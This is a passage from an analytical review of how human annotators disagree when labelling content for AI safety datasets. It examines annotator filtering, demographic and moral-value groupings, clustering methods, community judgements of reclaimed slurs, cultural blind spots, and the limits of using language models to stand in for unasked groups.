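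Neither criterion depends on agreement with other people, so this procedure is less likely to remove minority views than a consensus score. It could still remove some. A person who sincerely believed that a chatbot's words cannot harm anyone would rate every conversation safe, and might do so quickly. But the rule about identical ratings affects only the most extreme views, since an annotator who objected to just one conversation in a hundred would have a 97 per cent chance of objecting at least once in 350 conversations.

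Speed is harder to interpret. The work takes nearly 12 hours at the median pace, and people may get faster because they are practised, read fluently or have stopped caring.

Comparing the published counts before and after the removals shows who went:

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
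| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |

If removal had nothing to do with gender, a gap between men and women at least this large would occur about 3 per cent of the time. More men may have rushed, or more men may have thought everything was safe. It is impossible to tell which from the counts, but the second explanation would matter for the later comparisons, in which the remaining White men stood out and mostly chose "safe". The removals cannot explain why Latine annotators agreed so well with one another, because none of the 22 was removed.

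Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated the group association index only for the 104 who remained. The release includes the other 19 people's answers, so anyone can repeat the analysis with them. This seems worth doing, given how much a similar clean-up changed the index in the study by Pandita and colleagues. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from noise.

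### Asking again, and asking why

Developers can also give annotators some of the same items twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue for measuring how often annotators agree with themselves as well as with one another. In the earlier example, this separates the careful minority annotator, whose answers match 100 per cent of the time, from the guesser, whose answers match 58 per cent of the time, without any information about groups. It doesn't identify the person who always answers "no", because that person's answers always match too.

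Careful people also change their answers. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had annotators judge some images again after five months. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.788, while scores from different annotators correlated at 0.673. So some disagreement between people would remain even if they shared the same views.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated how subjective 250 texts were, then rated them all again. Their second ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with their own first ratings (0.579 and 0.419). Careless annotators would be unlikely to agree this well, so the two had probably changed how they understood the task. A developer who judged them only by self-agreement might have dismissed two careful annotators.

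Asking annotators for reasons can reveal mistakes that repetition misses. When the annotators in *VariErr NLI* reviewed their own explanations, the number of items with more than one label fell, and it fell further when they judged one another's. An annotator who withdraws a label has probably made a mistake. Rejection by colleagues is weaker evidence of a mistake, at least for a question such as offensiveness, where they may reject a reason only because they have never had the experience behind it.

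Attention checks depend on the developer knowing the right answer. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes 12 items its team had planned to use for quality control because earlier annotators had agreed on them unanimously. The new annotators varied even on items like these. Unanimity in a small panel is weak evidence of a single right answer, since the panel may include nobody with the minority view.

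A safer check uses questions whose answers do not depend on values. Kraus and Kroll give the example of counting how often a name appears in a document, where a different answer is almost certainly a mistake. A developer could mix in a few such questions and keep the subjective answers of everyone who passes, however unusual those answers are. Kraus and Kroll also recommend practice rounds and short tasks, which reduce careless answers.

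### Careful annotators, misleading differences

Groups can differ for reasons other than their views even if everyone works carefully. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran discuss the "foreign language effect", in which people find offensive phrases weaker in a second language. In D3, people from 21 countries rated English comments. If a region where English is mostly a second language gave low ratings, its annotators might be more tolerant, or the insults might have had less force for them. Asking the same people to rate translated comments would help separate the two explanations.

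Prabhakaran and colleagues mention a lack of training on a particular platform as a source of disagreement that developers would not want to keep. If annotators in two countries come from different platforms, a difference in training can look like a difference in culture.

Groups may also seem to differ because they rated different items. Suppose two groups with identical views each rate 100 comments, but one group's batch contains 40 hateful comments and the other's contains 20. The first group will appear twice as strict. Maurer and colleagues traced the spurious effect for Hindu annotators in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to the comments those annotators happened to receive.

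Maurer and colleagues gave every comment its own baseline, which should reduce this problem. But with only about four annotations per comment, there is little data for estimating each baseline, and a model may attribute some of a comment's mildness to the people who happened to rate it. None of the four datasets they analysed records which batch a comment belonged to, so later researchers cannot easily check whether this happened. Maurer and colleagues add that annotators may match the target population across a whole dataset even if only people from the largest groups rated many of the individual items.

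When developers assign the work, they can make sure that no group gets milder items than another. In DICES-350, every annotator rated every conversation. That is too expensive for a large dataset, but Goyal and colleagues achieved much the same balance by having five annotators from each of their three pools rate every comment.

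## Are demographic groups the right groups to compare?

The result of a comparison depends on how a researcher groups the annotators, even if careful annotators from every group rate the same items. Most of the studies described so far grouped them by gender, age, ethnicity or country. A researcher could instead group them by their moral values or by the way they annotate. These alternatives sometimes reveal divisions that demographic categories hide, but a division is hard to act on if nobody can describe the people on each side.

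### Why researchers use demographic categories

A developer can ask annotators their age or gender in a few seconds, before they start work, and so can set quotas. For D3, Davani and colleagues capped men and women at 60 per cent each in every region and required at least 15 per cent of annotators to be 50 or older, because older people use crowdsourcing platforms less. A developer can also compare the finished pool with a census. Nobody can set a quota for people who annotate in a certain way, because that only becomes clear once they have done the work.

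Many developers do not record even the simple attributes. According to *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, more than half of the datasets (78) have no information about annotators' demographics. Age and gender are each available for 33 datasets, sexual orientation for six and political leanings for three. Researchers who reuse these datasets can therefore compare men with women much more often than conservatives with liberals, regardless of which difference matters more.

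Demographic groups also differ in the abuse they are exposed to. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings by members of a targeted group with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. So a developer cannot correct outsiders' labels by assuming they always miss harm. *ModelCitizens* calls the two kinds of gap "missed harm" and "amplified harm", terms that treat the members' ratings as correct. That is a decision about whose judgement should count, though a reasonable one if the members bear the consequences.

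Members of a community may also share knowledge that helps them read a text. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), annotators marked the emotions in tweets written in African American Vernacular English. Agreement was low overall (a kappa of 0.32) and highest for joy and anger, particularly among in-group annotators.

### What these categories miss

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) that demographic differences explain only part of annotators' disagreement. They cite an earlier study of hate speech in which race helped to predict disagreement but gender and education did not. In that study, it also helped a great deal to know how annotators used social media and whether they thought toxic content online was a problem. Concern about toxic content is so close to the judgement itself that it may predict the annotations without explaining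 much. People who worry about toxic comments are likely to mark more comments as toxic, but that doesn't explain why they worry.

Some disagreement between groups has little to do with values. Fleisig and colleagues describe Venezuelan workers who seemed to mislabel images because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English equivalents. Comparing countries would detect this difference, but a researcher could easily mistake it for a cultural one. Annotators' answers also depend on what they think the labels are for. In another study that Fleisig and colleagues cite, people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. Two groups may therefore disagree only because they make different guesses about a task's purpose.

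The important social categories also differ between countries. Davani and colleagues used only widely recognised categories, so they did not analyse caste, and they did not ask about sexual orientation because it is highly sensitive. They set gender quotas only for men and women because in many countries annotators cannot safely report a non-binary gender. A dataset covering 21 countries is therefore limited to attributes that researchers can ask about in all of them, and may omit the one that matters most in a particular country.

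Regional averages can also hide differences between countries. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a companion analysis of the D3 annotators, found that annotators in China gave an average rating below 0.6, much lower than those in other countries. The average for the Sinosphere as a whole was 0.80. More than two-thirds of the Chinese annotators were aged 30 to 50, compared with less than half in every other country, so the low ratings may partly reflect who was recruited there.

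The same analysis attributes 39.5 per cent of the variance in ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9 per cent to countries and 0.7 per cent to regions. Country and region together account for about a twelfth of the variation between people. Inferring one annotator's view from a national average would be an ecological fallacy.

Fleisig and colleagues still support recruiting annotators by demographic group. They argue that people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree, and that groups may differ on particular topics even if they agree on most of a dataset. A small average difference between groups is therefore a weak reason for a developer to leave one out.

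### Grouping people by their moral values

Values are an obvious alternative, because Sap and colleagues found that attitudes predicted ratings of anti-Black posts better than race did. After rating their comments, the D3 annotators filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard". The answers give each annotator a score from 1 to 5 on each of six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity.

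Davani and colleagues used k-means to group annotators with similar scores into six clusters. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. They then calculated the group association index (GAI) for each cluster, as they had for each region.

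One moral cluster had a GAI of 1.46, higher than any region's, and another had 0.75. Both results remained significant after correction. The other four clusters scored between 0.97 and 1.05, not significantly different from 1. By contrast, six of the eight regions scored significantly above 1 before correction, and three still did after it. Davani and colleagues conclude that regions are generally more distinct than moral clusters.

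Even the two unusual clusters, with alphas of 0.18 and 0.07, may differ from other annotators mainly in consistency. If everyone else's alpha was about 0.11, consistency alone would give GAI values of about 1.28 and 0.80. That would account for more than half of the distance between each cluster's actual GAI and 1.

The clusters may also reflect how people answer questionnaires. Members of one cluster agreed most strongly with the statements on all six concerns, and members of another agreed least on most of them. Some people in the first cluster may tend to choose high numbers on any scale. They would then also rate comments as more offensive, and their answers to the questionnaire would seem to explain their annotations. The clusters also overlap with the regions, since most people in the high-agreement cluster came from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab region.

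*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* uses the scores directly, without clusters. It splits each person's care score into their country's average and their own deviation from it. People whose care score was one point above their national average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, a statistically significant difference. For purity, the effect was 0.05. A country's average care score had no significant effect (p = 0.087), and Davani and colleagues infer that individual values matter more than national ones. But the estimate for countries was 0.27, nearly twice the estimate for individuals, and with only 21 countries to compare, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

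The effect of an individual's moral values is also small. Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in the Sinosphere and Oceania to 1.19 in the Arab region. To produce a gap that large, two people's care scores would have to differ by 2.8 points on a scale that spans only four. Moral values therefore explain some of the disagreement within countries, but most of the variation between individuals must have other sources.

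Value scores can still show whose views a set of labels holds. Davani and colleagues found that agreement between Perspective API and annotators rose with the annotators' care scores, though by only 0.027 per point. A developer who wanted to correct this would have to give every annotator the questionnaire and decide what mix of values the dataset should have, without the census data that can guide the same decision for age.

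### Finding groups in the annotations themselves

Researchers can also group annotators using only their labels. The method in *Beyond Majority Voting* calculates kappa for each pair of annotators on the items both have judged. It subtracts kappa from 1 to get a distance, then uses k-means to group annotators who are close together.

Suppose annotators A and B have a kappa of 0.8, C and D have 0.7, and every other pair has 0.1. If a researcher asks for two clusters, an algorithm that groups annotators by agreement will put A with B and C with D. If the researcher asks for three, it will split one of the pairs, most likely C and D, even though they usually agree. The number of clusters is therefore evidence of how many views exist only if the researcher chose it from the data.

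Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, cluster individual annotations instead of people. They train a language model to predict each annotator's answer from the text and the annotator's ID number. The model produces a long list of numbers for each annotation that reflects both the text and the person. They compress these lists and group similar ones with k-means. One person's annotations can therefore belong to several clusters, or "voices", depending on the topic. They compare the politics and education of the annotators in each cluster with those of the whole dataset only after forming the clusters.

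The method was tested on sentences from news articles that 784 people had judged for bias, and on statements about global warming that 398 people had judged. On the news data, the best set-up produced 19 clusters. Seven of them differed from the dataset in political make-up by at least 10 percentage points, and four differed in education. So most clusters did not match a political group, and most did not match an educational one.

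Some of the matches could be chance. If a cluster contained the annotations of 40 people picked at random, its share of left-leaning annotators would differ from the overall share by at least 10 percentage points about one time in five. The number of clusters is also questionable. Vitsakis and colleagues chose it automatically, by maximising a score for how well separated the clusters were. Half of their 18 set-ups produced 19 clusters and none produced more, so 19 may have been the highest number the search allowed.

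The method can find combinations of traits that a researcher might not think to check. In one global-warming cluster, 66 per cent of annotators were Republicans and half had a higher degree, compared with 21 and 8 per cent of the whole dataset. Its annotators tended to take a position on technical statements that people in other clusters had marked as neutral. But Vitsakis and colleagues selected this cluster as an illustration, and others were less coherent. One news cluster contained both possible answers to the same sentence about transgender athletes, so it cannot represent a single opinion about that sentence.

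### Two ways of seeing racism

Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of clusters from the data in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*. Ten annotators each judged whether 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration were racist. All ten agreed that 23.8 per cent of the comments were not racist and that 5.2 per cent were. Alpha was 0.389. The most lenient annotator marked 379 comments as racist and the strictest marked 1,575.

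The model comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the comments take the place of the students and the annotators take the place of the questions. The probability that annotator j calls comment i racist is

P = Φ(λⱼθᵢ − γⱼ)

where θᵢ is the comment's severity, γⱼ is the annotator's threshold, and λⱼ measures how closely the annotator's answers follow severity. Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 50 per cent.

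Annotators A1 and A7 both have a λ of 1.47, but A1's threshold is 2.03 and A7's is 0.03. For a comment with a severity of 1, the model gives A1 a 29 per cent chance of answering "racist" and A7 a 93 per cent chance. It still puts them in the same cluster because they tend to rank the comments in the same order and differ only in strictness.

The model puts annotators in different clusters if a single ranking of the comments cannot describe their answers, and it estimates the severity of comments separately for each cluster. It adds clusters only as needed to fit the data. It found two, with six and four members, and their severity scores had a correlation of 0.60. Each cluster contained both strict and lenient people, so the division reflects different views about which comments are worse. The clusters differed most over political comments, where opinion and hostility are hard to separate.

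The model assigns each person to exactly one cluster, so it cannot represent someone who shares parts of both views. It also assumes that every answer is sincere. Cucco and colleagues suggest extending the model to allow for careless answers.

### Clusters that nobody can describe

Cucco and colleagues recruited people with similar social backgrounds and do not describe the social makeup of either cluster. Their result shows that even similar people can have systematically different views of racism, but a developer could not use it to decide whose views to include. If the six members of the larger cluster voted together, they would determine every majority label. The developer also could not tell whether the public is divided six to four, whether immigrants would side with the smaller cluster, or where to recruit more people like its members.

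Clustering may also put people together only because they all disagree with the majority. Suppose two minorities each depart from the majority's yes-or-no answers on 20 per cent of items, but never on the same items. Each minority then agrees with the majority on 80 per cent of items, but with the other minority on only 60 per cent. A method that grouped people mainly by their distance from the majority would still put the two minorities together.

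Methods that learn a profile of each annotator could place people with a minority view beside people who were not paying attention. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) trained a model that moves two annotators' profiles closer together if they give a text the same label. They added invented annotators, some of whom always voted with the majority and some always against it. The model clearly separated the profiles of the two kinds, and it also arranged real annotators partly by how often they matched the majority. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not distinguish real disagreement from noise.

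Asking annotators about themselves makes clusters easier to interpret. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that developers consider in advance what might divide people on a task and collect information about it. For comments on immigration, this could include whether annotators or their parents had migrated, which news they follow and how they vote. A developer could recruit by demographic group, cluster the annotations, and then check whether annotators' answers differ between clusters. The answers might still not show what distinguishes the clusters, but the developer would have more to check than age and gender. Vitsakis and colleagues warn that identifying a minority view also makes it easier to remove.

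### Disagreement inside the communities concerned

A community judging slurs aimed at its own members might be the group most likely to share a view. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this with reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group now use among themselves to show pride or friendship. Black annotators judged the n-word, LGBTQIA+ annotators judged the f-word (a slur against gay men), and women judged the b-word.

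The researchers selected 100 texts for each word from about 12,000 posts and from existing datasets. They recruited 21 annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three organisations for people who work in AI. Each annotator chose a word that their own community had reclaimed. For every text, they said whether the word was reclaimed or derogatory, who it was aimed at, and whether a moderation system should report the text as hate speech. They answered the last question twice, first assuming the author belonged to the community and then assuming the author did not. Seven annotators also gave interviews.

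The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for some of these questions.

| Question | b-word (9 annotators) | f-word (6 annotators) | n-word (6 annotators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Whom is it aimed at? | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

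Across all questions, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. These values are no higher than those for most demographic groups in DICES-350, even though the annotators were judging words directed at their own communities. Chance and colleagues conclude that recruiting annotators from a community is not enough to produce reliable labels.

However, alpha can also be low when people mostly agree. The −0.06 for outsiders' use of the n-word could have arisen because nearly everyone wanted nearly every text reported. Matches on such a common answer raise alpha very little.

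Some of the disagreement comes from missing context, because annotators saw only the text of each post. Two of them gave opposite labels to a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment", because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Some texts used the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette, and others used the b-word for a dog. More context could resolve disagreements like these without anyone changing their view of the slur.

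The study also had no outsiders annotate the same texts, so it cannot show whether community members agree more with one another than with outsiders. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* suggests that they sometimes do, at least about which emotion a tweet expresses. Chance and colleagues say that their annotators do not represent the three communities, and the groups were too small to do so. But the annotators worked in the same field and were recruited to be similar in education, so their disagreement is good evidence that sharing both a community and a profession does not guarantee a shared judgement.

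### What a group average stands for

If half of a group want a post reported and half do not, the average of 50 per cent estimates how likely a randomly chosen member is to want it reported. It does not describe any member's opinion. With only six annotators, the estimate is also rough, with a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

Averages over many texts can still be informative. Chance and colleagues compared the share of annotators who would report each text with the score that Perspective API gave it for attacking someone's identity. For texts containing the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 if annotators assumed the author was an outsider, but 0.42 if they assumed the author was Black. Perspective API scored all of these texts at 0.40 or higher. So although the six annotators often disagreed about individual texts, their combined answers suggest that the system treats Black authors'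 use of the word too much like outsiders' use.

A single member is a much less reliable guide to the group's majority view. For a group split 60/40 on every item, the table shows how often the majority of a random panel of members would match the group's majority.

| Members on the panel | Panel matches the group's majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 25 | 85% |

A developer who asks one member will record the view of a minority within the group on 40 per cent of items. The developer can't detect these mistakes from the data, because there is no second member to disagree. Recruiting more members reduces the error, but Fleisig and colleagues warn that this can unfairly burden a small community, especially if its members gain little from the system.

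A person chosen to represent a group may not accept the category. One trans interviewee had not reclaimed the f-word because they thought mainly cisgender gay men had reclaimed it. The study treated this person as an LGBTQIA+ annotator judging their own community's language, although by their own account they were an outsider to it.

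## Can the method reveal people who were never asked?

Disagreement between annotators cannot reveal the views of a group with no members in the annotator pool. Suppose five annotators from one country judge 100 comments and agree on all of them, so alpha is 1. They might have labeled 30 comments harmless that people in another country would find offensive, but alpha would still be 1. The group association index, nDFU and multilevel models have the same limitation because they only compare existing annotations. NUTMEG can fill in a group's missing labels only if the group has judged other items.

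A pool of similar annotators can therefore look like a consensus. If a group makes up a fifth of the pool and each item gets five annotators, the group will by chance miss about a third of the items, but a developer can at least see that gap. If the group is missing from every item, no calculation on the annotations can reveal its absence. To learn its views, somebody has to ask its members or find a believable substitute.

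### New annotators for old items

One remedy is to show an existing dataset's items to new people and compare their answers with the old labels. This works even if the developers never recorded who the original annotators were. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) did this in *NLPositionality* with 300 everyday actions from Social Chemistry, a dataset about what is socially acceptable, and 300 texts from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset. They favoured items that seemed likely to divide people.

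Santy and colleagues used unpaid annotators who visited LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. After judging some items, visitors saw how their answers compared with those of AI systems and of people like them. In total, 1,096 people from 87 countries made 16,299 annotations. For each group, the researchers averaged the annotations of every item and correlated the averages with the original labels.

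The labels in both datasets correlated most strongly with the answers of people from English-speaking countries, and more strongly with the answers of White annotators than with those of other large ethnic groups. Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets align best with Western, White, college-educated and younger people.

However, the groups differed greatly in size. As in POPQUORN, the smaller groups have noisier averages, which lowers their correlations even if everyone thinks alike. The last column of the table gives an estimate of the correlation each smaller group would have had if it shared the larger group's views and consistency. The estimate assumes that annotations were spread at random over the 300 Dynahate texts.

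| Smaller group | Annotations | Correlation with Dynahate | Larger group's correlation | Expected if views were the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black annotators (compared with White) | 287 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Lived longest in Latin America (compared with English-speaking countries) | 65 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Non-native English speakers (compared with native speakers) | 1,020 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

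The difference in group size is enough to explain the whole gap between Black and White annotators. For Latin America, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.6, which includes the expected value. The result for non-native speakers is stronger evidence of a real difference, since their correlation is well below the expected 0.59. Part of that shortfall reflects their lower agreement with one another (an alpha of 0.27, against 0.40 for native speakers), and some of them may have found the English harder.

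A small sample can also make a group look better represented than it is. West and South Asia has the highest correlation with Dynahate of any region of residence, 0.77, but that figure comes from only 21 annotations.

The volunteers were also unusual. About three-quarters of the hate speech annotations came from those who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, and all the volunteers had internet access and were curious enough to take an online test. If the Latin Americans who visit an English-language research site think more like Americans than their neighbours do, the comparison will understate the difference between the two regions.

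Pei and Jurgens used paid annotators to compare POPQUORN with Ruddit. The original Ruddit scores came from annotators who picked the most and least offensive comment in each small set, while the new annotators rated each comment separately. The two sets of judgements still correlated at 0.67 overall.

White annotators' ratings may have matched Ruddit best because there were more of them, and a later sample of the same data supports this explanation. For *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), Schäfer, Combs and colleagues drew three annotations at random for each comment. White annotators supplied 3,396 of the 4,500 annotations, Black annotators 559 and Asian annotators 336. A fairer test would draw one annotation per comment from each group, so that all the groups' averages were equally noisy.

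New annotators also cannot make up for items that nobody collected. Santy and colleagues give the example of "presstitute", an insult for journalists in India. A team that starts from American comments may never include the word, and then Indian annotators who judge its dataset cannot object to the word.

### How many datasets record culture?

Re-annotation would be less necessary if developers recorded where their annotators came from. Saakyan and colleagues looked for safety datasets with this information. They followed citations from well-known datasets and searched major AI conference papers for the terms "culture", "dataset" and "safety". Of 1,062 candidate records, only eight reported both the annotators' demographics and a geographic attribute such as country of birth.

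Those eight are the datasets in the regression analysis described earlier. The 0.75 per cent is their share of the papers found by keyword search, not of all safety datasets, because the search also finds papers that contain no annotations. Eight is still a small number, since the search covered the main places where such datasets appear. Only three of the eight covered more than ten countries, and none balanced its annotators by both culture and demographics.

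### Items that only one part of the world calls unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues then estimated how many items a less varied pool would have mislabelled. They divided countries into four quadrants by the two value scales behind the cultural zones (traditional to secular, and survival to self-expression). They call an item culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant would judge it unsafe. A pool without that quadrant would label it safe.

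The score takes account of how few annotators each quadrant has. It starts by treating every possible share of "unsafe" answers in a quadrant, θ, as equally likely. If k out of n annotators call the item unsafe, θ then follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. From this comes H, the probability that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe:

H(q) = P(θ > 0.5)

The sensitivity score for quadrant q multiplies its H by the probability that each of the other quadrants would call the item safe:

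S(q) = H(q) × ∏ (1 − H(r)), for every other quadrant r

An item counts as sensitive if S is above 0.5 for one quadrant. A quadrant is included only if it has at least three annotators on the item, and they generally cannot all share one gender, age group or ethnicity.

One item in D3 is an angry comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will take to "wise up". None of the eight annotators from secular, self-expressive countries called it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

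- **Five out of five:** H = 1 − 0.5⁶ = 0.984.
- **None out of eight:** H = 0.5⁹ = 0.002.
- **Score:** S = 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) = 0.98.

If no other quadrant had enough annotators, the method would rate this comment as almost certainly sensitive. The table shows how often the method flagged items in each dataset, at the main threshold of 0.5 and a stricter one of 0.7. CulturalFrames and PRISM are missing because their annotators from different cultures did not judge the same items.

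| Dataset | Average annotators per item | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 32 | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES-990 | 52 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| CREHate | 26 | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| NLPositionality (9 usable items) | 18 | 11.1% | 0% |
| D3 | 30 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Severity (66 items) | 742 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Average | | 10.5% | 3.4% |

Saakyan and colleagues summarise the result as a false negative rate of roughly 10 per cent. That figure is easy to misread because it adds together the items flagged for all the quadrants. In D3, leaving out only the traditional, survival-oriented countries would lose the 289 items that they alone called unsafe (6.5 per cent of the usable items). Leaving out only the secular, survival-oriented countries would lose 12 items (0.3 per cent).

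The figure for secular, survival-oriented countries is low partly because they had enough suitable annotators on only about 1,265 of D3's 4,453 usable items. The method cannot flag an item for a quadrant that did not judge it, so although the analysis is designed to find blind spots, it misses the groups with the least data. In CREHate, the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant has no usable annotations.

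### How many would chance flag?

With three annotators per quadrant, a flag can rest on very little evidence. If two of the three call an item unsafe in one quadrant and none do in another, S is 0.69 × 0.94 = 0.64, which is enough for a flag. Changing one answer in either quadrant could remove it.

Some items will therefore be flagged even if culture makes no difference. Suppose two quadrants have identical views, and the items range evenly from those nobody would call unsafe to those everybody would. Chance alone would flag 13 per cent of items with three annotators per quadrant and 9 per cent with eight. At the stricter threshold, the rate with eight annotators falls to 3 per cent. These rates are close to the published averages.

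More quadrants make false flags rarer, because every other quadrant has to call the item safe. With three quadrants, about the average in D3, chance alone would flag 4 to 5 per cent of items. That is somewhat less than half of D3's 10.9 per cent, but D3's creators deliberately chose many divisive comments, and chance has the most effect on items near an even split.

DICES-990 provides better evidence. Its annotators came from only two countries, India and the United States, with about 26 from each on a typical conversation. In the same scenario, chance would flag about 5 per cent of items, but the actual rate was 13.1 per cent. Indian annotators alone also called 107 conversations unsafe, while American annotators alone called 23 unsafe. If the two countries had the same views, these numbers should be closer.

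Even this lopsidedness could come from a few unusually strict Indian annotators, because the same 120 or so annotators each judged many conversations. Randomly reassigning whole annotators to countries, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did for the group association index, would show how often chance alone produces such lopsidedness. Saakyan and colleagues report how the rate changes with the threshold, but they don't report this test. Until someone runs it, the 10 per cent is better read as an upper estimate of cultural disagreements than as a count of them.

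The quadrants are also a rough stand-in for culture. They group Orthodox European countries with Confucian ones, although Saakyan and colleagues note that these differ substantially. The researchers assigned DIVE's annotators to quadrants by country of birth, but all the annotators lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Emigrants therefore represent the quadrants they left, and they may not think like the people who stayed.

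### Can a language model stand in for the missing group?

Asking a language model how an absent group would answer costs little. Schäfer and colleagues paid $54 for all their experiments with GPT-4o. But a model's own answers already resemble those of some groups more than others. Occhipinti and colleagues gave 23 models no demographic information and compared their answers with each group's on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The models were closest to White and college-educated annotators. The average gap in similarity between White and Black annotators was 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.089 for models without that training. There was almost no gap between men and women.

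A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving about a third of a model's answers by one point on the five-point scale. Occhipinti and colleagues also checked their group comparisons using methods that account for unequal numbers of annotators, so the objection to Dynahate and Ruddit applies less to their result.

Schäfer and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On offensiveness, the models' ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators'. The distance also grew by about 0.01 points for each year of an annotator's age, so a 40-year age difference could matter more than race. All the demographic attributes together explained little of the distance between the models' ratings and people's.

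Naming the missing group in the prompt does not reliably help. Occhipinti and colleagues measured exaggerated shifts, and Schäfer and colleagues found that irrelevant details, such as a house number and a favourite colour, sometimes changed the answers more than demographic details did. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether estimates based on such prompts captured each group's actual distribution of answers. They never did for some groups, and people aged 50 and over were among those the models represented poorly. The paper concludes that a demographic label in a prompt "is not a substitute for human annotation from that group".

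Saakyan and colleagues tried to predict whether each cultural quadrant would call an item unsafe. They trained two small models on quadrant verdicts and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, with descriptions of the quadrants' values. The models beat a rule that always answers "unsafe" on DICES-990 and CREHate, but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants. Larger models might do better, but their predictions would be scored against the same noisy verdicts. If three annotators decide a quadrant's verdict, even a perfect prediction of what most people in that quadrant think will sometimes count as wrong.

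The strongest case for substitution comes from Amin and colleagues. They asked models to estimate what percentage of a group would call a comment toxic, rather than to answer as one member of the group. For 120 comments, they compared these estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of the group. A single model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

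This is less surprising than it sounds, because a few answers give a poor estimate of a percentage. If 30 per cent of women would call a comment toxic, the average of four women's answers has a typical error of 23 percentage points, so a model can be as accurate as that average and still be quite wrong. With 50 women, the typical error falls to 6 points.

The groups in this test were men, women and non-binary people. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse for rare or very specific groups, because the models have less data about them. The researchers also had to ask the people concerned to find out that the estimates were good. A developer has no way to tell a good estimate from a stereotype for a group that nobody has asked.

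Models may be more useful for deciding which items to show to people. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to separate D3's 485 sensitive items from 485 that every quadrant had called safe. The better one had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for flagging everything. A classifier would score about 0.72 if it found 75 per cent of the sensitive items and wrongly flagged 34 per cent of the safe ones. If one item in ten were sensitive and the rest safe, only one in five of its flags would be right, which is still twice the rate for items chosen at random. The classifier did not work on CREHate or DICES-990, and it has to learn from groups that have already answered.

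A developer who used only models as annotators could face the original problem again. Xu and Jurgens warn that language models' judgements compress human disagreement, so a panel of models may appear to agree for the same reason that a uniform pool of annotators does.

### Recruiting people directly

Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, asked the missing people directly instead. Their benchmark covers Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Local teams recruited the annotators and also wrote the items, which helps to cover words and customs that an outside team would not think to include. Each item combines a short question with an image. In one, a user asks whether to give someone the object in the picture, a clock. Giving a clock is taboo in Chinese-speaking cultures because the phrase for it sounds like the one for attending a funeral.

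The benchmark contains 6,448 prompts, including translations. Three local annotators judged each model response in a sample separately for safety and cultural appropriateness. A response that encourages someone to give the clock is safe but culturally inappropriate, and a single label for harm would have hidden that difference.

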